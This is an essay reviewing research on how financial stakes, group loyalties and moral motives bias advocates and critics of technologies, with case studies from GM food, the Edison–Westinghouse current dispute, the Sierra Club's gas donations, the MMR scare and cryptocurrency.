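If people used every new fact to defend their group, evidence would push the two sides apart. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported this effect when supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and said they had become surer of their views. Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that this result was a product of weak research designs. The 1979 study relied on people's own reports of how much they had changed and did not randomly assign them to different evidence. When Coppock and a colleague randomly assigned the evidence and measured attitudes directly, the two sides did not move apart.

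In many randomised experiments on subjects such as immigration, gun control and free trade, Coppock found that people moved a little in the direction of the argument they read, and that groups that disagreed moved by about the same amount. Suppose 70 per cent of one party and 30 per cent of another support nuclear power, and an article raises support by 4 points in each. Support is now 74 and 34 per cent, and the parties are still 40 points apart.

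This seems to conflict with the nanotechnology experiment, in which groups moved in opposite directions. The conflict may be partly due to chance, since that experiment had only 350 people in the relevant group. Its participants also read arguments for both sides at once, so they had more room to choose which to believe. The political setting may matter as well. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports two experiments, with 6,020 participants in total, on arguments for and against Barack Obama's health care law. As its title suggests, partisans can learn from evidence but resist it more when the political atmosphere is hostile.

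Groups can still matter when their opinions move in parallel. Coppock thinks the large gaps between groups exist mainly because people follow cues about what their side believes and because the two sides see different information. On this account, a person's group affects her opinion of a technology mostly through what she hears and from whom, and much less by distorting her reasoning. The small effects in the other experiments are consistent with this account. It also suggests that a good argument from a critic or advocate will usually be somewhat persuasive if it reaches the other side's audience.

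### Opposition to genetically modified food

Theories about political identity do not easily explain opinions about genetically modified food, because Americans disagree about it but mostly not along party lines. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that genetically modified food was worse for health than other food. Smaller groups, such as people who buy organic food, may matter more, and questions about party would not identify them.

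A popular explanation for opposition to a technology is that opponents do not understand the science. Philip Fernbach, Nicholas Light and colleagues tested this in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019). They asked people in the United States, France and Germany how well they understood GM food, then gave them a quiz on science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood it. They found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change.

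The gap between claimed and measured knowledge would make opponents hard to teach, since people who think they understand a subject have little reason to read about it. But people who choose the ends of one survey scale may tend to choose the ends of others, which would link extreme opposition to high claims of knowledge. A science quiz also leaves out much that opponents may know and care about, such as seed patents and the market power of a few companies. The results are correlations, so they cannot show that ignorance causes opposition.

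Other researchers think that many opponents' views don't depend on what they know. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), found that 64 per cent of their American participants opposed GM food. Of these, 71 per cent said it should be banned no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks. The researchers called this group moral absolutists and found that they were more easily disgusted than other people. If the researchers are right, studies showing that the food is safe will not change most opponents' minds.

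Edward Royzman, Corey Cusimano and colleagues dispute this, arguing that people who choose the absolutist answer often do so because they expect harm. It is hard for people who believe a food is dangerous to imagine that its risks are minor, so they may instead answer a question that seems more sensible to them. On that view, many supposed absolutists would change their minds if they came to believe that the food was safe.

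For *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (2019), Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues taught students about GM food over five weeks. Those who learned the science became more favorable to GM food and more willing to eat it. At least some opposition therefore responds to evidence. But few students are committed campaigners, so the study is weak evidence of how the strongest opponents would respond.

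### People who think that morals should guide belief

In *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021) review experiments that cast doubt on psychologists' usual assumption that people want to be objective and fail without noticing, as in Kunda's "illusion of objectivity". In one experiment, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence suggested a 70 per cent chance that he would divorce. Most agreed that the evidence suggested this, yet judged him more justified if he believed that the chance was zero. Participants in other experiments wanted people to believe the best of a friend, or to be overconfident about a business they had already started, but not about one they were still deciding whether to start.

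*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) found that many people approve of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence their factual beliefs. Those who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved did not. The study did not assign people these attitudes, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. Even people who said only evidence should count were more willing to treat an anecdote as evidence when it served a moral purpose.

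These experiments were not about technologies, but the same attitude could affect both sides of a dispute over one. A critic may feel she owes it to people who blame a product for their illness to believe them. An advocate may feel that doubting a treatment betrays the patients waiting for it. Telling either of them that they are biased would probably achieve little, because they may see the bias as a form of decency.

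### Is one political side more biased?

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), by Peter Ditto and colleagues, combined the results of 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment compared how people judged the same information when it suited their politics and when it did not. The average bias, expressed as a correlation where 0 means no bias, was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

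Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that the choice of experiments made a finding of equal bias likely, and they cited other research in which conservatives were on average more dogmatic and less reflective. They also argued that the experiments did not measure bias, because differing prior beliefs could explain the results. Ditto and colleagues answered that the experiments covered the main political disputes of the day and gave both sides a similar chance to show bias. They said they had also chosen the designs least open to the objection about prior beliefs.

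The objection about prior beliefs is serious, but it weakens both positions. If these experiments cannot show that liberals and conservatives are biased, they cannot show that conservatives are more biased either. The newer studies mostly support Ditto's side. Barron and colleagues found that thinking about values moved people on both the left and the right, and Stagnaro and colleagues found no sign that numeracy increased bias in either camp.

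Even if the two sides are equally biased in experiments, their beliefs about a particular technology may not be equally accurate. Experimenters show both sides the same information, but in ordinary life people hear different things from the politicians and media they trust. If one party's leaders spread more false claims about a vaccine, its supporters will hold more false beliefs about it, even if they reason as well as everyone else.

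## What do the critics of a technology stand to gain?

The critics of a technology can have the same kinds of stake as its advocates. A rival company may pay them, years of campaigning may make it embarrassing to change their minds, and their friends or colleagues may expect them to disapprove. Researchers have studied critics' stakes much less than advocates'. Most reviews of funding compare studies that a product's maker paid for with all the others, so a study that a competitor paid for can end up among the "independent" ones. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* also complains that bias without industry ties goes ignored. Journals ask about payments far more often than about campaigning. The evidence on critics with a financial stake therefore consists mostly of single cases revealed by journalists or leaked letters, which show that such stakes exist but not how common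 they are.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known theory of critics' financial interests comes from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Laws in parts of the United States closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

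In 1976 Yandle had joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to oppose costly rules, but some were afraid that he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He concluded that companies often want protection from competition and new technology, and that a rule can protect them while the public thinks it serves only the public interest. This works best when many people are already worried about something, as they were about alcohol. The companies and the worried people need not cooperate, or even know about each other. Sometimes they do cooperate, as when a co-founder of Ripple, a company tied to a rival cryptocurrency, paid for an environmental campaign against bitcoin mining.

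Advocates of a technology can form the same kind of alliance. If patients and a drug company both press for quick approval of a drug, the patients are the Baptists, who make the moral case, and the company is the bootlegger, which stands to profit.

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by a former official, reports the same pattern under several US administrations, though the moral arguments that succeeded varied. But almost every rule helps some company, so it is easy to find a bootlegger afterwards. Yandle called his original theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory is more convincing when there is evidence that the company paid or lobbied. Even then, it explains only why a rule has support, and the Baptists may still be right about alcohol.

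### Harold Brown and alternating current

In the 1880s Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current, and George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current, which was cheaper to send over long distances because it could travel at high voltage. In June 1888 Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, wrote to a New York newspaper that companies used the deadlier alternating current only to save money on copper wire. Edison lent him a laboratory. Brown then showed an audience at Columbia College that a dog survived 1,000 volts of direct current but died from 300 volts of alternating current. He campaigned for a legal limit of 300 volts, which would have removed the main advantage of Westinghouse's system.

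Westinghouse accused Harold P. Brown of working for Edison. In *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Times*, written in December 1888, Brown denied "emphatically" that he was or ever had been employed by Edison or his companies. That may have been true at the time, but copies of his later correspondence, which the Edison archive at Rutgers University files under *Letter from Edison Electric Light Co, Frank Seymour Hastings*, show how closely the two men worked together. In March 1889, while he was advising the city of Scranton, Brown asked Edison for a testimonial to show the mayor, and Edison sent one. Ten days later, Brown asked Edison to approve $5,000 for two projects: obtaining Westinghouse generators for New York's first electric chairs, and challenging Westinghouse to a public test of efficiency. A third company, Thomson-Houston, would "apparently" be behind them. Brown wrote that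 this would "head off investors".

*Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* (May 1889) thanks Edison for a note that had allowed Brown to arrange the matter, and says that Brown had supplied the generators. The letters do not prove that he received the full $5,000. The public learned of Brown's connection to Edison that August, when a newspaper published letters stolen from his office.

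Brown was right that the wires were dangerous. In a letter to Edison that November, he counted 40 deaths from high-voltage alternating current, 11 of them in the past three months. The count comes from a campaigner, but people certainly were dying, and alternating current at the frequencies used for power is more dangerous than direct current of the same strength. His remedy was much less sound. New York protected people in the street by moving the wires underground, without giving up alternating current, and electricity grids around the world came to depend on that current. Edison's side seems to have helped a critic who already agreed with it, since Brown published his opinion before Edison lent him the laboratory. Companies may do the same when they choose which researchers to fund.

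### The Sierra Club and natural gas

The Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, began a campaign against coal power in 2002. From 2007 to 2010 it took more than $26 million from people and subsidiaries connected with Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's largest gas producers, according to *Clean Energy*, an account by the club's executive director, Michael Brune. Chesapeake could expect to sell more gas if power companies stopped burning coal.

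The donations to the Sierra Club were anonymous. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* reported that in 2009 Brune's predecessor, Carl Pope, travelled with Chesapeake's chief executive to promote gas over coal. Brune learned of the money when he took over in 2010. He persuaded the board to stop accepting it and to turn down another $30 million, about a quarter of the Club's annual budget, but the Club did not tell its members. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don’t Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012) reported that when two members asked Brune early in 2012 whether the Club had taken gas money, he answered, "We do not and will not take any money from Chesapeake". This was true of the Club's current policy but left out the earlier donations, which became public within days.

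The criticism of coal was sound. George Mason University's *New paper in Science quantifies mortality risk from power-plant pollution* (2023) describes a study that attributed 460,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants. The Club had also been campaigning against coal for five years before the first donation, so the gas money cannot explain why the campaign started.

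The money may have affected what the Sierra Club did not criticise. Local members worried about fracking, which releases gas by pumping water and chemicals into rock. In the Club's *Fracking* (2012), some of them recall that most of the national board members they approached knew little about it, and that the few who did repeated that the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel". After the donations ended, the Club campaigned to use as little gas as possible. This fits the suspicion that the money had bought its silence, but the Club had changed its director at about the same time, and complaints about fracking were growing. Brune said the donations came with no conditions. Other environmentalists also favoured gas over coal in those years, so the Club might have held the same view without the money. Nobody can now tell which explanation is right, and because the donations were secret, people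 had reason to doubt even an honest opinion.

### Andrew Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children, which linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. A solicitor who was preparing a lawsuit against the vaccine's makers had hired Wakefield two years earlier at £150 an hour, according to Brian Deer's *Secrets of the MMR scare*. Wakefield eventually received £435,643 plus expenses. He did not disclose this when the paper came out, and the father of one of the children did not know about it.

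The money came from legal aid, a public fund that pays for people's lawyers. Deer's *MMR doctor given legal aid thousands* (2006) reported that doctors and scientists recruited to support the lawsuit received a total of £3.4 million. Lawyers took about two-thirds of the £15 million spent, according to Spiked (2007). Wakefield also planned to sell diagnostic kits, at first mainly to people involved in litigation, and MinnPost (2011) reports that he began some of this business before doctors had fully examined the first child in the study. A finding that the vaccine was harmless would have hurt both the lawsuit and the business.

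The criticism was false. Large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism. *The Lancet* retracted the paper, and Deer concluded that it had misrepresented the medical histories of the 12 children (CIDRAP News, *Report says 1998 vaccine-autism study was fraud*, 2011). Wakefield denies fraud. If Deer is right, this case shows dishonesty more than motivated reasoning. Most parents who then refused the vaccine had no money at stake. They were frightened by a paper whose lead author had interests they could not have known about.

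### Organic food and genetically modified crops

Companies that sell organic or non-GM food gain when shoppers distrust GM crops. One seller of non-GM grain helped pay for the study of stomach inflammation in pigs. The paper named the company, so readers could know about its interest.

Organic food companies also funded Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist at Washington State University, who calculated that GM crops had increased the use of weedkillers on American farms. His criticism was better founded, because farmers did spray much more of the weedkiller glyphosate once they could plant crops that survived it. But the weight of weedkiller sprayed is a poor measure of harm, because some weedkillers are far more toxic than others.

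Nobody seems to have measured how much research on GM crops organic companies have funded, or whether that research favours them. Guillemaud and colleagues compared papers with and without ties to GM crop companies, so any papers that organic companies funded would have counted as having no tie. If there were many such papers, and they were unusually hostile to GM crops, organic companies' funding would explain part of the gap the study found between the two groups.

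### White hat bias

Even an unpaid critic may distort evidence out of a wish to do good. In *White hat bias* (2010), Mark Cope and David Allison named this bias after the heroes of old Westerns and defined it as distorting information "in the service of what may be perceived to be righteous ends".

Cope and Allison took two studies of sugary drinks and obesity, from 2004 and 2006, with some results that were statistically significant and some that were not, so a later writer could choose which to mention. They looked at 165 papers that cited the first study and 41 that cited the second, according to FoodNavigator's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009). The economist Jayson Lusk quotes the results in *Do Scientists Mislead?*

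| How later papers described the findings | 2004 study | 2006 study |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated the evidence against sugary drinks | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Understated it | 3.5% | 0% |
| Described it accurately and completely | 12.7% | 33% |

The 3.5 per cent represents only four papers, so the percentages for the 2004 study must be based on about 114 of the 165 papers. Exaggerations outnumbered understatements by 24 to 1, and random carelessness would have produced a more even split. But scientists writing about any subject tend to cite significant results and forget the others, which would also have made the evidence against sugary drinks look stronger. Cope and Allison could not tell whether zeal or this habit caused the exaggerations. They found a similar pattern in papers claiming that breastfeeding protects against obesity, where this habit would also have made the evidence look stronger.

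Cope and Allison had received money from food and drink companies, some with an interest in sugary drinks, and from other sources. Cope had also just taken a job with a company that makes soy ingredients. Allison said that no industry contact had prompted the research.

Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* gives the example of a paper reporting that vaping raised the risk of heart attacks. Many of the heart attacks in the data had happened years before the people started vaping, and the journal retracted the paper. Advocates of a technology can have the same bias when they think it will save lives. Of 437 articles that cited a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19, 55.8 per cent reported only its benefits and 6.4 per cent only its harms. Some of that imbalance is reasonable, because the trial's main finding was a benefit.

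### Careers, audiences and missed gains

Critics can also benefit professionally. *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* suggests that nutrition researchers gain little by agreeing with industry and risk stigma or exclusion from expert committees if they work with it. The paper calls its explanations "pure guesswork", and they cover only one field. Researchers in a field that depends on company grants may well face the opposite pressure.

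A writer whose subscribers pay to read that a technology is a sham would probably lose many of them if she changed her mind. A promoter with a channel for enthusiasts has the same problem. No studies seem to measure how much such an audience changes what either of them believes. Writers and their readers could also agree because readers look for writers who already share their views.

Holders of cryptocurrency often say that critics are bitter because they missed the chance to get rich. This is plausible, since people who miss a good offer often refuse a slightly worse one later, an effect psychologists call inaction inertia. But refusing to buy something is different from believing that it is worthless. In the most relevant experiment, Hartzmark and colleagues sold people shares in imaginary goods. If missing a gain made people scornful, those who did not own a good should have been too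 pessimistic about it after its price rose, but their estimates were close to correct. They had missed only small sums and had never told anyone that the good was worthless, so the experiment doesn't rule out bitterness in people who missed a fortune after years of public scepticism. The claim is also hard to disprove in any particular case, because the critic may have stayed out for the reasons he now gives in public.

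### Are critics as biased as advocates?

Laboratory experiments show that people on either side can be biased, but most cannot show which side is more biased. Mayraz's farmers forecast higher wheat prices than his bakers, but he had no neutral group, so the farmers' forecasts might have been too high, the bakers' too low, or both. The same uncertainty applies to the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution or the defence.

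Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains, so the side with more to lose may be the more biased one. Depending on the technology, that could be its critics or its supporters.

Published research gives no general answer either. Better experiments on phone radiation moved the evidence towards the industry's position, while the evidence on sugary drinks moved towards the critics'. Among 133 articles on the drinks' health effects published between 2001 and 2013, 82 per cent of the independent ones concluded that the drinks were harmful, at least with some qualification, compared with 7 per cent of those with industry ties. By the mid-2010s the main nutrition bodies agreed that the drinks were harmful. Some independent papers may have exaggerated, as Cope and Allison believed, but the industry papers were much further from the consensus. That consensus is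 an imperfect standard, because the same zeal could have influenced the experts who formed it.

Whichever side has more money can pay for more research and publicity, even if its members are no more biased. It is hard to say which side usually has more. PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and their trade association spent more than $40 million on lobbying in 2009, when the US Congress was considering a tax on sugary drinks. Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, publicly gave $50 million to the Sierra Club's campaign against coal. Charitable foundations also fund many of the groups that warn about AI. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they can't be compared directly.

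Each side's total spending would also be hard to define, because a company that sells one technology may pay the critics of another. Chesapeake's donations count both as money for critics of coal and as money for advocates of gas. The owners of a technology probably have more at stake in most disputes, since they profit directly from its success, while a critic usually profits from its failure only by selling a rival product, suing its makers or betting against it. No one seems to have measured the stakes or spending of advocates and critics across a range of technologies.

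## How did stakes and loyalties shape the argument over cryptocurrency?

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users, rather than a bank, keep a shared public record of payments. Miners add payments to the record by racing to solve puzzles on specialised computers, a system called proof-of-work, and the winner of each race receives new coins.

Anyone can look up the prices of Bitcoin and the thousands of cryptocurrencies that followed it, so some claims by their supporters and opponents are unusually easy to check.

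### Do owners expect more because they own?

In the third quarter of 2021, American households that owned cryptocurrency expected it to return 22 per cent over the next year, while those that owned none expected 7 per cent. Weber, Candia and colleagues asked again in spring 2025 and found a smaller gap, with owners expecting 13.8 per cent and non-owners 4.7 per cent (*Do You Even Crypto, Bro?*, 2026).

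These averages leave out most people, because in 2021, 87 per cent of non-owners and 54 per cent of owners answered "I don't know". Among non-owners who gave a number, about half said roughly zero. Many owners said 40 or 50 per cent, and some said 100, the highest answer allowed. Bitcoin's price fell over the following year, so both groups were too hopeful, owners more so.

People may have bought cryptocurrency because they were hopeful about it, or become hopeful because they had bought it. In 2022 owners of gold expected it to return 9.9 per cent and non-owners expected 10.3, and Weber and colleagues found no gap for stocks or bonds either. If owning an asset usually made people more hopeful about it, gold owners should have expected higher returns than non-owners. This favours the first explanation, a selection effect. But people are much less certain about cryptocurrency than about gold,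 which leaves more room for bias, so owning it may have a stronger influence on their expectations.

An experiment in the 2025 survey gives better evidence about cause. Weber and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of households that bitcoin had returned 14.3 per cent over the past 12 months. Those households raised their forecasts for cryptocurrency by 3.2 percentage points relative to a group that received no information. Another group saw a chart of the same year's prices and raised theirs by 1.2 points. Both groups then wanted to hold about 2 percentage points more of their financial wealth in cryptocurrency than the uninformed group, which wanted to hold 4.3 per cent on average. By the next survey they were about 2.5 points more likely to own some, a large change given that only about 11 per cent of households had owned any before the experiment.

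Beliefs can therefore lead people to buy, but the experiment does not show that this explains the whole gap. The experiments with imaginary shares showed that owning can also change beliefs. The experiment on buying needs repeating, because two earlier versions, which divided households among 18 different messages, gave no consistent results.

The information about past returns was true but of little use for predicting future ones. Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its value in the year to November 2022, and an equally true message sent at that point might have put people off. A promoter can choose when to quote past returns. The message had the strongest effect on people who had stayed out because they knew little about cryptocurrency, and no effect on those who already thought it a bad investment.

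Politics and age may influence both whether people own cryptocurrency and how optimistic they are about it. After controlling for income and other differences, Weber and colleagues found that Libertarian Party supporters were 7.5 percentage points more likely than Democrats to own cryptocurrency, and people aged 40 or under were 13 points more likely than those over 60. In 2025, 11 per cent of owners still said they held cryptocurrency as protection against inflation, although it had done badly when inflation surged after 2021.

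### Paid promoters and the crypto press

Some advocates took money to promote cryptocurrencies. In June 2021 the television celebrity Kim Kardashian promoted a token called EthereumMax on Instagram. She marked the post as an advertisement but did not say that the promoters had paid her $250,000. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged her over the omission, and in October 2022 she settled for $1.26 million without admitting or denying the charge. By then the token had lost almost all its value.

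John McAfee, who made his name in antivirus software, forecast in 2017 that bitcoin would reach $500,000 within three years, and later raised this to $1 million by the end of 2020. In January 2020 he called the forecast a ruse to attract new users. He may have been lying when he made it, or he may have disowned a sincere forecast because it was about to fail. The SEC later accused him of taking more than $23 million to promote other coins while pretending to be impartial. He died in 2021, before the case went to trial.

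*Crypto-influencers* (2024), by Kenneth Merkley, Joseph Pacelli and colleagues, examined coin prices after about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent promoters in 2021 and 2022. Prices typically rose just after a tweet and then fell over a longer period. The pattern was strongest for small coins and for promoters who called themselves experts. The tweets don't show which promoters were paid or sold while prices were up, and promoters may simply have picked coins that were already overheating, but their followers lost money either way.

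Other paid advocates shared the risk. Bindseil and Schaaf (2025), in *The distributional consequences of Bitcoin*, quote the American football player Tom Brady, who in May 2021 called himself a "big believer" in bitcoin's future. A month later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX announced that Brady would be its ambassador and own shares in it. Those shares became worthless when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Brady may well have believed what he said, like the Canadian financial advisers who bought the funds they sold, but his sincerity did not make it good advice.

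In December 2022 the news site Axios revealed that Michael McCaffrey, chief executive of the cryptocurrency news site The Block, had secretly borrowed about $43 million from Alameda Research, a trading firm and sister company of FTX. He had used the money to buy out The Block's other investors, run the company and buy property in the Bahamas. McCaffrey resigned, and his successor said there was no evidence that McCaffrey had tried to influence coverage. Journalists who did not know about the loans could not have set out to protect the lender, but their chief executive controlled the budget, and readers could not allow for an undisclosed conflict.

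The Block's competitor CoinDesk also had a conflict of interest, but a public one: its owner, Digital Currency Group, had cryptocurrency businesses of its own. On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the report. Genesis, a lender that Digital Currency Group also owned, had money stuck at FTX. Genesis stopped withdrawals within days and went bankrupt the following January.

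CoinDesk's report shows that an owner's interests do not always determine what a newsroom publishes. It is weaker evidence that CoinDesk knowingly acted against its owner's interests, because its journalists probably did not foresee what would happen to Genesis, and a reporter gains a great deal from a scoop.

Cryptocurrency companies also spent $119 million to influence the 2024 US elections, almost half of all corporate election spending at that point, according to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen that Bindseil and Schaaf cite. In September 2024 alone, three groups with cryptocurrency funding spent $62 million on video advertisements that never mentioned cryptocurrency. Viewers had no reason to think cryptocurrency was involved, so they could not take the funders' stake into account when judging the message.

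### A rival funds a campaign against mining

In March 2022 Greenpeace USA, the Environmental Working Group and other organisations began a campaign to cut bitcoin's electricity use. Chris Larsen, co-founder of Ripple, a company tied to the rival cryptocurrency XRP, gave the campaign $5 million. Locke (2022) reported in *Climate groups say Bitcoin can be 99% greener with one key change* that the campaign wanted bitcoin to abandon proof-of-work for a method such as proof-of-stake, in which people who put up coins as a deposit check the payments without mining.

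Larsen said that he was not trying to "bring down a rival cryptocurrency" and that Ripple was not involved. Bitcoin's supporters were unconvinced. *Bitcoin's 'Judas'* (Locke, 2022) recounts that they asked why he had bought advertisements instead of proposing a change to bitcoin's developers, and why he had singled out bitcoin when many other coins used proof-of-work. Larsen replied that most other cryptocurrencies were moving away from proof-of-work, and suggested that Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, might overtake bitcoin because of the energy issue.

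Larsen's financial motive is less clear than it looks, because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. When bitcoin fell 13 per cent on 3 December 2026, XRP also fell sharply, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). A campaign that badly damaged confidence in bitcoin could have cost Larsen money, although one that moved buyers from bitcoin to XRP would have helped him. The public also knew about his donation from the start, unlike the gas industry's secret donations to the Sierra Club, which Michael Brune, a spokesman for the campaign, had stopped.

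The campaign was right on the technical point that the change could make bitcoin 99 per cent greener. When Ethereum switched to proof-of-stake six months later, its electricity use fell by more than 99 per cent.

The campaign was much less realistic about how to achieve this. It believed that about 50 leading miners, exchanges and developers could change bitcoin's code. Jerry Brito of Coin Center, a think tank that supports cryptocurrency, told Locke that previous attempts to do this through a few key companies had failed. If only some users adopted new code, bitcoin would split into two currencies and the old one would continue. Miners would also have to support a change that made their own machines worthless. Brito's organisation has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but John Wu agreed that a switch was very unlikely, and his company supports Avalanche, a competitor that already uses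 proof-of-stake. Bitcoin still uses proof-of-work.

### Could bitcoin alone break the climate target?

The most alarming claim about mining came from researchers with no obvious financial stake. In *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C* (2018), Camilo Mora and colleagues at the University of Hawaii calculated bitcoin's 2017 emissions and projected future emissions if people adopted it as quickly as they had adopted technologies such as credit cards. They concluded that bitcoin could produce enough carbon dioxide to push warming above 2°C within three decades.

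*Nature Climate Change*, which had published the paper, ran three critical replies in 2019. Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected that Mora's team had included old machines that would have lost money in 2017, and so had greatly overestimated that year's emissions. Nicolas Houy made a similar point about the future, arguing that miners will not use electricity that costs more than they earn. Mora and colleagues stood by their warning.

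The projection also assumed that emissions grow with the number of payments. But miners receive the same new coins whether they process many payments or few, so more payments do not require much more electricity. Nor could bitcoin have handled the payments. It can record about seven a second, which is

7 × 86,400 ≈ 600,000 a day, or about 220 million a year

Mora and colleagues started from a world total of about 314 billion cashless payments a year, roughly 1,400 times as many as Bitcoin's transaction limit allowed. Bitcoin's users could raise that limit or settle small payments outside the main record, but neither change would make electricity use rise in proportion to the number of payments.

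Electricity use depends mainly on what miners earn. If they receive *N* new coins a year, each worth *P*, and a kilowatt-hour costs them *c*, then apart from the small fees that users pay, they cannot for long use more than

*N* × *P* / *c*

Bitcoin miners have received about 164,000 new coins a year since 2024. If they spent the full value of those coins on electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what large miners pay, they could buy about 410 terawatt-hours a year when a coin is worth $126,000 and 138 when it is worth $42,000. The number of new coins halves about every four years, so this limit falls unless the price at least doubles in that time.

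The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, whose estimates both sides cite, put bitcoin's actual electricity use in 2025 at about 138 terawatt-hours a year, around half a per cent of the world's electricity, and its emissions at about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Thirty years at that rate would produce 1.2 billion tonnes, about a tenth of 1 per cent of the very roughly 1,000 billion tonnes the world can still emit before it is likely to pass 2°C. The 2018 claim was wrong by a factor of hundreds, although bitcoin emits about as much as a small industrial country. If the price stays near $42,000, bitcoin's electricity use should fall, because miners would otherwise spend everything they earn on power.

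Koomey had written a guide for Coin Center on estimating bitcoin's electricity use, which gave critics of mining a reason to suspect him. He had also spent two decades correcting inflated estimates of how much electricity computers use. That history could count as expertise or as a prior commitment, but the arithmetic above does not depend on either reading.

Both sides still use misleading energy figures. *Bitcoin's last stand* (Bindseil and Schaaf, 2022) compares the hardware used up by one transaction to two smartphones, which wrongly suggests that each extra payment causes that much waste. Supporters often quote Cambridge's finding that about 52 per cent of miners' electricity comes from renewable or nuclear sources. That figure is based on a survey of mining companies with about half of the network's computing power, and companies with clean electricity had more reason to answer.

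### Two central bankers and their critics

Ulrich Bindseil and Jürgen Schaaf were working on payments at the European Central Bank (ECB) when they wrote *Bitcoin's last stand*, which appeared a few weeks after FTX collapsed. They thought bitcoin's steadier price was probably "an artificially induced last gasp before the road to irrelevance", and said that big investors had the strongest incentives to keep the euphoria going. In their *ETF approval for bitcoin* (2024), written after US regulators let ordinary investors buy funds that hold bitcoin, they put its fair value at "still zero", as The Block reported that February. Later that year they released the first version of their paper on bitcoin's distributional consequences.

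Bindseil and Schaaf had interests too. Bindseil ran the department responsible for payments while the ECB was preparing a digital euro, which some bitcoin supporters see as a competitor. Both men had also publicly predicted bitcoin's decline, and its price had since risen. The published paper declares no conflicts of interest, though it names their employer and says the views are their own. Au (2025) argues that the ECB's stance on cryptocurrency reflected efforts to preserve its legitimacy and control over money. That may explain the bank's policy, but it does not show what these two officials believed. People who distrust private currencies may also be more likely to join a central bank.

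Bindseil and Schaaf argued in 2024 that bitcoin would harm people even if its price rose for good, as its advocates forecast. If bitcoin does not help the economy produce more, an early buyer who sells some coins to buy a car gets a car that someone else must go without.

They illustrate this with two equal groups. Each earns 2 units a year from work and owns real assets, such as buildings, worth 50, which yield 2 per cent. Early holders also own bitcoin worth 10, and its price grows by 10 per cent a year. Each year they sell the latecomers bitcoin worth 2 per cent of the gap between the two groups' holdings. The latecomers pay half by consuming less and half by handing over real assets. If *D* is the gap in bitcoin holdings, and *R* is a group's real assets, the two groups consume

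early holders: 2 + 0.02 × *R* + 0.01 × *D*

latecomers: 2 + 0.02 × *R* − 0.01 × *D*

Without bitcoin, each group would consume 3 units a year. After 35 years, these equations give the early holders 3.94 and the latecomers 2.06. The total is still 6 because Bindseil and Schaaf assume it cannot change.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that when holders spend their gains, everyone else's consumption falls by as much. There is good evidence that holders spend some of their gains. In *The Effects of Cryptocurrency Wealth on Household Consumption and Investment*, Aiello, Baker and colleagues (2024) used American bank and card records to estimate that households spend about 9 cents of each extra dollar of cryptocurrency wealth, and that their spending on housing pushes up local house prices. But this does not show that others consume less by the same amount. The same argument would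 apply to any rise in the price of gold beyond what its practical uses justify.

The latecomers are not obviously poorer, either. After 35 years in the model, they hold bitcoin worth about 105, more than all the real assets in the economy. They can spend that wealth only by selling the bitcoin to someone else, who becomes the next latecomer. The argument is sound if bitcoin produces nothing of value, so the dispute is over whether it does.

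Bindseil and Schaaf responded to criticism. In an early version of their paper, they wrote that a lasting rise in bitcoin's price "impoverishes both non-holders and latecomers". In the published version, they call the effects on people who never hold bitcoin "less straightforward" and say that in one extreme case there are none. They still tell non-holders in the conclusion that bitcoin as an investment relies on redistribution "at their expense", which goes further than their analysis.

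Dennis Porter, who heads the lobby group Satoshi Action Fund, initiated a reply to the ECB paper and announced it as a "Full Academic Rebuttal", according to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site. The reply's title accused the paper of bias. CryptoSlate's *Satoshi Action Fund rebut ECB Bitcoin critique, highlighting flaws in recent analysis* shows that all four of the reply's writers had ties to bitcoin. Porter and Murray Rudd came from Satoshi Action Education, Freddie New from Bitcoin Policy UK and Allen Farrington from Axiom, an investment firm. The four had at least as much at stake as the people they accused. They argued that the ECB paper had overlooked how widely people hold bitcoin and what its technology can do.

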